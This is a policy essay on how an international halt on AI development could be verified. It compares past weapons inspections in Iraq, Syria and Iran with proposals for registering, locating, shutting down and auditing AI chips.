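A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. On 3 April the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. According to the UN's chronology, Iraq had to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of its weapons of mass destruction and of all missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. It had 15 days to declare what it had and where. Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and the Security Council created a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for the rest.

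The IAEA's first team began work on 15 May, the day after an agreement on the rights and immunities of UNSCOM's staff took effect. UNSCOM's first chemical inspection started on 9 June and its first missile inspection on 30 June.

Iraq's declaration of 18 April listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles, and denied having a biological weapons programme. The inspectors soon had reason to distrust it. In late June they tried to stop vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that use powerful magnets to enrich uranium. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them away, but international inspectors later supervised the destruction of the equipment. In September another team found a large archive on Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials took back some of the documents and kept the team in a car park for four days because it would not hand over the rest. They let the inspectors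 leave with the papers after the Security Council's president threatened enforcement. Within about four months of arriving, inspectors had exposed the secret nuclear programme that routine safeguards had missed.

Iraq did not admit to another 89 missiles and more chemical weapons until March 1992. It had secretly destroyed most of them the previous summer, which made the accounting harder because inspectors had to rely on wreckage and paperwork instead of counting the weapons.

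The biological programme stayed hidden longest. Iraq told the first biological inspection team in August 1991 that it had done only defensive research, and it kept to this story for almost four years. A draft chronology by CBW Events describes a team of 21 that visited 30 sites in April 1994 to check Iraq's biological declarations. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme only in July 1995, after UNSCOM confronted it with what the UN calls irrefutable evidence, but still denied putting biological agents into weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, the general who had been responsible for all of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons and handed over a large collection of documents from a chicken farm. These led to further disclosures about the nerve agent VX and the nuclear programme.

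UNSCOM needed those four years even though its powers went far beyond what most states would accept. It flew its own helicopters, used an American U-2 spy plane, installed remote-controlled cameras and had the right to stop vehicles on the road. Iraq still delayed it. UNSCOM had reliable information that the Ministry of Agriculture held an archive on banned weapons, but in July 1992 Iraq kept its inspectors out. When they finally entered, the evidence suggested that someone had removed material. In September 1997 inspectors waiting to enter another site filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping ash in a river.

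The UN had expected Iraq's disarmament to be quick and smooth, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Instead, the inspectors left in 1998 with important questions still open. By then, the Washington Institute had complained that the Security Council was responding less and less vigorously to Iraqi obstruction, and an expert panel had unanimously found Iraq's latest biological declaration incomplete and technically flawed. Yet American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no significant stockpiles. Seven years of very intrusive inspections had helped remove most of the weapons but had not created confidence that they were gone.

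### Syria: four days from decision to arrival

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes against the Syrian government. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons by mid-2014. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day and agreed to apply it provisionally until it took effect a month later. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council endorsed the plan. The inspectors could therefore rely on both Syria's treaty commitment and a Security Council resolution.

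The OPCW-UN Joint Mission reported that an advance team of 19 OPCW inspectors and 14 UN staff reached Damascus on 1 October. They travelled overland from Beirut with visas from the Syrian government. The OPCW had been carrying out inspections for 16 years, so it could send experienced people with established procedures into a country at war.

Destruction began on 6 October, before Syria had submitted its full declaration, which B2's *First step in Syria's plan to dismantle chemical weapons* (2013) dates to 24 October. According to a Middle East Eye timeline, by the end of October Syria had no working equipment left at its declared production sites, and its declared stock of more than 1,000 tonnes was under tamper-proof seals. By 7 November inspectors had verified all but one of the 23 declared sites. Sealing the stock was quick, needed only simple equipment, and gave the mission time to arrange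 the much harder job of moving the chemicals through a war zone.

Shipments began in January 2014, and the last declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June. TASS reported that they totaled 1,300 tons and that 12 former production facilities had yet to be destroyed that autumn. The joint mission closed on 30 September. UN News' *With its mandate completed, OPCW-UN mission draws down in Syria* (2014) quotes the OPCW's head calling it an excellent example of practical cooperation.

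That praise was fair for the declared stock, but the declaration had gaps. The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to resolve them, which it could not do while Bashar al-Assad's government remained in power. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the government responsible. Wasil and colleagues note that Syria lost some of its rights as an OPCW member because it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections.

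The mission removed 1,300 tons of dangerous chemicals from a country in civil war, which was worth doing even if Syria's list was incomplete. An AI halt might gain less from partial compliance. A government that declared and switched off most of its data centres but kept one large hidden site for research could come out of the halt ahead of a rival that had stopped completely.

### Iran: a freeze built on existing safeguards

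The IAEA had inspected Iran's declared nuclear sites under a safeguards agreement since 1974, and from 2002 it also investigated work that Iran had concealed. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal* reports that the agency's Iran Task Force, created in 2012, had a staff of 50 before the 2015 nuclear deal.

On 24 November 2013, Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed on an interim deal. Iran would limit its nuclear work for six months in return for some sanctions relief, while the parties negotiated a permanent agreement. Of the three cases, this is the closest to an emergency halt on AI, because it was meant to stop an activity from advancing before the parties had agreed on long-term rules.

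The IAEA's *Monitoring and Verification in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014) lists the terms. Iran would not enrich uranium above 5 per cent uranium-235; a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. It would install no more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and would dilute or convert its stock of 20 per cent material. Inspectors could enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day to check the records of their surveillance cameras. They also gained managed access to centrifuge workshops and uranium mines.

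In his *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors*, IAEA director general Yukiya Amano said he would need nearly twice the staff for verification in Iran. The agency estimated the extra cost at 6 million euros for six months. It could cover only half a million by rearranging other work, and the rest had to come from voluntary contributions. The agency also reportedly called some inspectors back from retirement, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center.

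On 13 January 2014, Iran and the six powers asked the IAEA to verify their deal, which took effect on 20 January. The IAEA (2014) gave its board a first report that same day, four days before the board considered the new task. Inspectors could confirm a lot on the first day because they already knew the declared facilities. For example, they confirmed that nobody was separating plutonium at two facilities they had been watching. On Iran's promise not to open new enrichment sites, however, the IAEA (2014) recorded only that it had received a letter from Iran dated 18 January.

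The permanent agreement followed in July 2015 and took effect on 16 January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had carried out the first steps. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, sets out the agreement's main limits. Iran could run no more than 5,060 centrifuges of specified types for ten years. For 15 years it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally, and the parties committed to resolving any dispute over access within 24 days.

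The IAEA planned to move 18 experienced inspectors from other work to its Iran team and to train new ones. Officials told GAO that the agency's existing technical resources were sufficient. The IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016) reports that more than twice as many staff were working on Iran as before 2014, and that surveillance systems were sending almost twice as many images a day. By 2018 inspectors were spending a combined 3,000 days a year in Iran and had placed about 2,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment, according to the IAEA.

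The agreement allowed much longer, potentially almost eight years, for checking that nothing was hidden. The United States and the European Union were to lift further sanctions in October 2023, or earlier if the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" for Iran. Officials told GAO that finding undeclared material and activities was the IAEA's greatest challenge.

The agency never reached that point. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, then gradually abandoned them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

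In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. In September Iran agreed to procedures for their return but cancelled them in November. According to PBS, it did let inspectors visit each undamaged facility at least once before new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 interrupted the work again. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before mid-November were at the Bushehr power station. That month an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

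Before the June 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. This stock would contain as much as 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within about a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check the stock for almost a year and a half. Commercial satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The agency also did not know exactly where Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant was.

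The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, describes the IAEA as fully prepared to resume its work at short notice, so lack of preparation was not the problem.

### Would the same conditions hold for the United States and China?

| Case | From decision to start of inspections | Progress on declared items | Confidence that nothing was hidden |
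|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 42 days (nuclear); 67 days (chemical) | About three years to destroy most chemical agents and production equipment | Not reached in seven years |
| Syria, 2013 | 4 days | 37 days to verify all but one of the declared sites; nearly nine months to remove the stock | Not reached under Assad |
| Iran, interim deal | 57 days | First report on the first day | Not reached |
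| Iran, 2015 agreement | About six months | First steps confirmed by the first day | Up to eight years allowed; not reached before Iran cut access in 2021 |

Three things made these quick starts possible. The inspectors mostly came from organisations that already had trained staff and tested instruments. They knew what kinds of objects they were looking for. And the state let them in, either because it had little choice or because it badly wanted what it would get in return.

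No organisation has trained inspectors or tested instruments for AI on the scale the IAEA and OPCW had. When the IAEA needed more people for Iran, it could move inspectors from other countries and ask retired ones to return. UNSCOM is a more encouraging precedent, because it was new and still had a chemical team in the field less than ten weeks after Resolution 687. But its first chairman, Rolf Ekéus, had taken part in the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and chemists and missile engineers had known for decades how to identify what his teams had to find. A new AI inspectorate could probably recruit people to count chips just as quickly. It would have more trouble finding people who had checked what a large data centre was computing, and even more trouble finding instruments that both governments trusted. Governments could train such people in advance at modest cost, judging by the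 roughly $10 million a year that the IAEA expected to need for the extra work under the 2015 agreement.

Chips also come closest to meeting the second condition, because they are physical objects that inspectors can list and seal, like Syria's containers or Iran's centrifuges. A large training run is harder to recognise among permitted work. Capability research most resembles Iraq's biological programme, in which much of the equipment also had peaceful uses, and what it was for mattered more than the equipment itself. UNSCOM exposed that programme through a long investigation, then learned much more from a defector and hidden documents. Inspectors checking an AI halt might likewise learn more from company staff and internal records than from the machines, but Iraq's example gives little reason to expect quick results.

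Access is the hardest condition to reproduce. Iraq had just lost a war and was under an oil embargo, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States bombed it in January 1993 during a dispute that included UNSCOM's flights. Syria faced the threat of air strikes and depended on Russia, which had helped to draft the plan. Iran wanted sanctions lifted. Neither the United States nor China could put comparable pressure on the other without enormous risk, and both can veto Security Council resolutions. The major powers have not stayed united even on Iran. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that China and Russia voted against the November 2025 resolution demanding Iran's full compliance.

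Both countries would therefore have to want mutual access. Wasil and colleagues expect the amount of transparency that states accept in AI agreements to depend on how large those states think the risks are, and they see early signs that Chinese leaders take the risks seriously. After a bad enough scare, each government might admit inspectors in exchange for access to the other country, because it could not otherwise be sure that the other had stopped. Each would also have leverage over the other, since a government that expelled foreign inspectors could expect to lose its own access abroad. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no such access to lose, because they did not inspect anyone in return.

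Mutual inspection also takes more negotiation, because each side has to decide which secrets it is willing to expose. The INF inspections, the closest precedent, started quickly, but only after years of talks. None of the three crises shows that two rivals of similar strength can open their most valuable facilities to each other within weeks.

The Iran interim deal suggests a more modest version. The two governments could agree to a renewable six-month freeze, with daily visits to a list of known data centres, while they worked on better methods. Even this would be harder than in Iran, where the IAEA had decades of records to compare with what it saw. For hidden sites and small-scale research, each government might at first have little more than the other's written promise that there were none.

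## Finding and counting the chips

Daily visits to known data centres would prove little if a large share of the chips were somewhere else, so most proposals begin by accounting for the chips. One example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. It recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The plan's first steps include taking joint control of new chips and locating the existing ones.

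### Why proposals start from chips

Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) call computing power a particularly effective point for governments to intervene, compared with data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm in moments, but a chip has to be made in a factory and can only be in one place at a time.

Buildings are a poorer guide to where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, and probably only a small fraction of them hold AI chips. Operators can also move chips between buildings or use several buildings for one training run. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

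An agreement would have to define an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart borrow the definition in US export controls, which is based on a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether its maker markets it for data centres. This definition leaves out phones and ordinary computers. Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing for Plan A, defends the omission in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could do in secret. Military chips are a more serious gap. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons to face severe political challenges, so a register would probably omit some military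 chips.

### From factory records to a register

Inspectors would first have to work out how many chips exist. Factories print processors on silicon discs called wafers, and a standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100. If a factory's records show 100,000 wafers of one design, it made at most about six million processors. Some of those will have been defective, and the factory could hide 300,000 working chips by overstating its defect rate by five percentage points.

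Memory makers' records provide a second total. Each processor needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. If a design uses five stacks and the memory makers delivered 25 million for it, the factory can have finished at most five million chips. Sellers' invoices give a third total and name the buyers, though the names are not always reliable. Chinese firms have used shell companies to get past chip factories' checks on their customers.

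The next step is to compare these totals with what owners declare. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling published by the US research institute Epoch AI, gives an example. According to press reports, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. An inspector with both figures would know to question Megaspeed, though nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China.

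Some of the necessary records may already exist. Alexander writes that in January 2026 the Trump administration began to require bank-style identity checks on chipmakers' customers, as part of a decision to allow sales of certain chips to China. IFP recommends that the US Commerce Department track sales of American chips. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the history of chips sold before such records were kept. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips that then existed, only public estimates that were often very uncertain.

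Inspectors would then check random samples of the listed chips at the declared sites. A sample of 30 chips is enough to expose a loss of 10 per cent, but exposing a loss of 1 per cent takes about 300. The inspectors would have to open the servers, because a standard H100 server holds eight chips and one with only four looks the same from the outside.

A count is valid only on the day of the visit, so inspectors would also have to make sure the chips stayed in place. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras on the chips and controls around the site, in case chips could be moved out and back between visits. They also suggest moving chips to a few facilities, while letting the chips' owners keep using them remotely. Plan A does this with almost all chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes licensed data centres, or "whitesites", that each country opens to the other's auditors.

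The register would also have to track chips until they are destroyed. If owners retired four million chips a year and falsely reported 5 per cent of them as destroyed, they would add 200,000 to a hidden stock every year. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction, as they did with missiles.

Inspectors can count new chips at the factory and follow them to the data centre. They can also track the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, since a secret factory would need them. Scher and Thiergart think tracking these machines could probably prevent covert production for years, but they add that highly capable AI might help a state find another way to make chips. Production may also become less concentrated. Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, describes a Chinese drive to bring nearly every major part of the chip supply chain into the country. Inspectors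 would then need the same access to Chinese factories as to TSMC's, and the United States would have fewer foreign records for checking what inspectors were shown.

Scher and Thiergart think a register could be ready in less than a year. The difficulty is access, because foreign inspectors would have to enter the most valuable facilities in both countries.

### Checking location from a distance

A chip that could prove its own location would reduce the need for visits. The method works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

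The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they must go there and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Even over a perfect radio link, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow the area further.

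An operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is inside a permitted region, though it cannot distinguish between neighbouring buildings. Governments might welcome this imprecision, because the method would not reveal a sensitive site's exact location.

The method works only if the chip's private key stays secret. If a state extracted the key, a cheap device near the server could answer in place of the chip while the chip was used elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key, but Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well Nvidia has protected it, and they doubt that existing chips could withstand the most capable states. A state could spend as long as it liked taking a chip apart in its own laboratory. Better protected chips would take at least two years to develop. A secure enclosure fitted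 around existing chips might be quicker, but someone would first have to find the chips. The method also does not cover chips that were never registered, so it can replace some of the cameras but not the search through factory records.

### Searching for hidden data centres

Governments would also look for undeclared sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to catalogue more than 500 AI supercomputers, counting any system that, when it started up, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading one. The paper estimates that these are only 10 to 20 per cent of those that exist, even though few people are trying to hide them. Intelligence agencies can also use satellites, intercepted messages and informants, so the estimate is a poor guide to what they would miss. It does suggest that they would have many unfamiliar sites to sort through.

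How easily a site can be found depends mostly on its size. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and roughly twice that once the rest of the server and the cooling are included. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized city. The power company would know about it, and satellite images would probably show the substation and the cooling equipment. A site with 5,000 chips needs about seven megawatts, an ordinary load for a factory or a commercial data centre. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same computing power becomes easier to hide over time.

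Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres might work if inspectors only had to find sites with more than 50,000 chips. They expect smaller sites to be too easy to hide, either by putting AI chips among other computers or by building in secret, although a whistleblower might still reveal them. They would use satellites, power grid analysis and spies only to support the chip count. The United States may not have these tools ready, since IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation.

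### Several sites acting as one

If a hidden project could spread a training run over many small sites, it would not need a large one. In ordinary training, all the chips work on the same model and combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Suppose a model has a trillion weights that fill two terabytes, and each step takes ten seconds. Sending the weights over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 160 seconds. If distant sites exchanged the whole model after every step, their chips would spend 94 per cent of the time waiting.

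Distributed training avoids most of this delay by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. Combining them every 500 steps would cut the waiting to about 3 per cent. However, the copies drift apart in the meantime, so the run may need more computation to reach the same result.

How well this works at scale is uncertain. Alexander writes that the largest successful decentralised run was only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, though he gives no source for the figure. If he is right, nobody has yet publicly done what a hidden network of small sites would need to do to train a model at frontier scale. But companies that can build one large data centre have little reason to accept the drawbacks of twenty small ones. Scher and Thiergart warn against judging the limits of what a state could do by what companies do to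 save money, and they assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement.

The technique means that inspectors must look for smaller sites. They could concentrate on places with the power supply of a city if every hidden site needed 100,000 chips. But if sixty sites with 5,000 chips each can do the work of one site with 300,000, they have to check thousands of ordinary buildings. Finding one of the sixty would remove less than 2 per cent of the project's chips, though it would reveal that the state was cheating.

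### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's smuggling study estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3 per cent of the global stock. That implies a world total of about 22 million.

The study estimated smuggling in two ways. The first started with chips that court documents and journalists had reported leaving legal channels, allowed for undetected cases, and gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell, and gave about 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter.

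Smuggling also appears to have grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates it at 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. CNAS (2025), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, gives a similar median estimate for 2024, around 140,000 chips, but with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

China's own production is harder to estimate because Epoch AI's study does not separate it from legal imports. The study's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from the two sources combined. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US export rules, accounts for about 220,000 of them. With smuggled chips, China's total would be around 1.9 million, less than a tenth of the world's stock.

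### What an untracked 1.5 per cent could do

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to be able to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to others. The missing 1.5 per cent of 22 million H100-equivalents would be 330,000.

If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, 330,000 chips perform 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. The hidden chips could repeat that run in less than two days. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. The hidden chips could perform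 10²⁶ operations in nine days.

| Share of chips tracked | Untracked H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,100,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 days |
| 98.5% | 330,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 9 days |
| 99.5% | 110,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 26 days |
| 99.9% | 22,000 | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 132 days |

These are upper limits, because they assume that one state controls all the missing chips and can make them work together efficiently. In reality, some would be broken, lost in bad records or scattered among small owners. But even if inspectors tracked 99.9 per cent of the world's chips, the rest could reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in under five months. The stock is also growing. Plan A assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, which means the total more than doubles each year. At that point, 1.5 per cent would be three million chips, capable of about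 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

### How Plan A models a covert project

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both countries carry out their parts competently. Alexander's figure of 98.5 per cent leaves 1.5 per cent, slightly worse than the pessimistic end of this range. The AI Futures Project's median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75 per cent of an assumed world total of 200 million, before allowing for the chance of detection. One branch of the scenario uses a hidden project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

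Plan A expects a hidden project of that size to progress slowly, because it treats computing power as a main driver of AI progress. The project would have 500,000 chips, while about 100 million worked on AI research in the open. Alexander reports Plan A's calculation that the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and a decisive strategic advantage. This depends partly on how many research ideas leak to the hidden project. Plan A tries to limit these leaks by getting most of its progress from more chips, which a hidden project cannot copy, and by holding back improvements in algorithms.

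The smuggling figures give reason to doubt the 98.5 per cent. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips has a range of 1.3 million, about 6 per cent of the world's stock, so analysts working from public evidence cannot yet measure this one flow to within 1.5 per cent of that stock. Inspectors would have much better evidence, including company accounts and access to Chinese data centres. China might also declare its smuggled chips, since it would have no legal reason to hide them under an agreement with the United States. But it could leave these chips off its list more easily than any others, because the sellers' records show them somewhere else.

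The authors acknowledge that their team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain. They worry much more about such projects if the agreement starts when AI systems are already rapidly speeding up AI research, which might well be when a crisis begins. A covert project would then start with an AI system that can do capable research, and the estimate of more than a decade would no longer apply.

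A complete halt would make a hidden project even more valuable. Under Plan A, the rest of the world keeps developing AI, so a cheater has to catch up with competitors who are still advancing. In a discussion of the scenario alongside the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic proposed dismantling the chip supply chain instead. A co-author of the plan replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain one if everyone else had stopped, because it could slowly improve its algorithms for years.

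The critic thought espionage would have a better than 70 per cent chance of exposing such a project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years, with no replacements. Both figures are personal guesses, but the second is a reason to include chip production in a halt. A hidden stock that cannot grow becomes less dangerous as it wears out, unless better algorithms make up for the loss.

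A sudden crisis would also shorten the year that Plan A gives a cheating government to prepare, leaving it only weeks to hide chips. It could still keep any chips it had already acquired secretly, and inspectors without sales records from the preceding years would be unlikely to notice them.

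## Checking what known chips are used for

Even if inspectors could find every chip, they would still have to make sure that none was being used for forbidden work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that plans for a halt generally rely on limiting access to large numbers of AI chips or on monitoring them, which can mean simply shutting them off. Shutting chips off takes almost no new equipment, but letting them do permitted work takes more, and much of the equipment for distinguishing permitted from forbidden work does not exist yet.

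### Switching chips off

To shut down a data centre, inspectors need a list of its chips and permission to enter. The operator turns off the servers and opens the circuit breakers. Inspectors then seal the breakers and server racks, install cameras and put a meter on the power line. From then on, the meter should show little more power use than the lighting needs.

Cheating at a closed site would be easy to notice. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 140 megawatts when it is working. If the site were closed and the operator secretly restarted 1,000 of the chips, it would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which would stand out immediately. At a working site, the same 1.4 megawatts would be 1 per cent of the normal load and could pass for an ordinary fluctuation.

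*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes powering off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify and continuing to check that it stays off. They consider closing a whole facility a reliable last resort, because the operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. Powering chips off also stays effective as algorithms improve, because a chip without power cannot compute.

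The main drawback of a complete shutdown is that it also stops other work on the same system. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls it too drastic for this reason and because not every threat requires it. Seals also do not physically prevent a government from expelling the inspectors and restarting its chips, and only give the other side a warning.

Governments would therefore probably ask for exceptions, which could quickly become too large to ignore. If they left a fifth of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents running for essential services, those chips could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about 16 hours. The AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. To verify compliance, inspectors would need to know what the running chips were doing.

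### Limiting the connections between chips

One way to prevent large training runs while keeping chips running is to restrict the connections between them. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips running a chatbot only have to take in questions and send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, which would keep their fast connections within the group but could exchange very little data with the outside. Inspectors would have to check the cables and network equipment and make sure nobody changed them, but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think restricting the connections this way would probably take only minor modifications to existing technology.

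Suppose a group of 128 chips produces 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or 0.4 megabytes at about four bytes each. A limit of 5 megabytes a second would leave plenty of room for questions and answers. At the limit, sending the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model would take 4.6 days. If several groups trained copies of the model and combined them after every 500 ten-second steps, they would train for less than an hour and a half, then wait 4.6 days for the weights to transfer.

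One group of 128 chips could not do a large run alone either. If the chips were H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would need more than 60 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The limit would be less effective if engineers found ways to send less data. Compressing the weights a hundredfold would cut each exchange to 67 minutes and leave the chips idle less than half the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It also finds no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training but permit legitimate high-performance computing. This is a serious gap, because five of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on data links.

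Inspectors would also have to watch what people carried between groups, since two terabytes fit on one small storage drive. A group of 128 chips is large enough for many research experiments and some post-training. Limiting the connections between groups could therefore help verify the absence of large training runs, but not of dangerous research.

### Measuring power and activity

Sensors outside the chips can record their power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Software then compares the readings with examples of known work to estimate what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips often compute and exchange results in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. During inference, power use depends more on how many people are using the service.

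These readings are weak evidence if a capable state is trying to hide a training run. The state can change how the work looks from outside, and the software learns from operators who are not trying to hide theirs. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect it to be difficult to classify workloads by power use, although they think temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could then record known workloads on the same machines. Baker and colleagues treat this kind of classification as a supplement, since correctly identifying a workload as training does not show whether the training is permitted.

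Baker and colleagues see more promise in using the sensors to check whether the declared work matches what the chips did. Inspectors can estimate how many operations a chip performed from its power use and compare the estimate with the operator's declaration. They would look for jobs that took too long, chips that used more power than their jobs needed, and detailed readings that did not fit the declared work.

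The difficulty is that these measurements are imprecise. If inspectors can estimate the work done at a site with 100,000 chips only to within 5 per cent, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Reducing the error might require a sensor for every chip, which means making and installing millions of them. One sensor for each rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues conclude that such measurements are suitable when a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern. That is probably truer early in an agreement than later, when algorithms have improved.

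### Re-running samples of declared work

Compute accounting requires the operator to record what every chip did. The record for each job lists which chips ran it, how long it took, the code and data, and the results. The operator also saves copies of the model during training. Inspectors pick parts of the recorded work at random and rerun them on a machine they trust. To check a piece of training, they start from one saved copy, repeat the declared steps and see whether they get the next saved copy. To check inference, they give the declared model a recorded question and compare its answer with the recorded one.

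If the records are accurate, inspectors can add up the chip-hours they explain and see whether enough are left over for a violation.

Inspectors do not have to repeat much of the work. If a share *f* of the declared pieces is false and they re-run *n* pieces chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 1 per cent of the pieces false and 300 re-run, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

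| Share of declared work that is false | 30 pieces re-run | 300 pieces re-run | 3,000 pieces re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The size of the sample depends on the share of false work that inspectors want to catch, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers, and each piece of the record covers one server for one hour. A month's record would then contain nine million pieces. Re-running 300 of them would take one trusted server of the same speed 12.5 days, so inspectors could check a very large site with a small rack of servers.

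But even 1 per cent of a large stock is a lot of computing. It amounts to 1,000 chips at a 100,000-chip site and about 220,000 chips worldwide. Inspectors would have to re-run 3,000 pieces to bring the world figure down to 22,000 with the same confidence.

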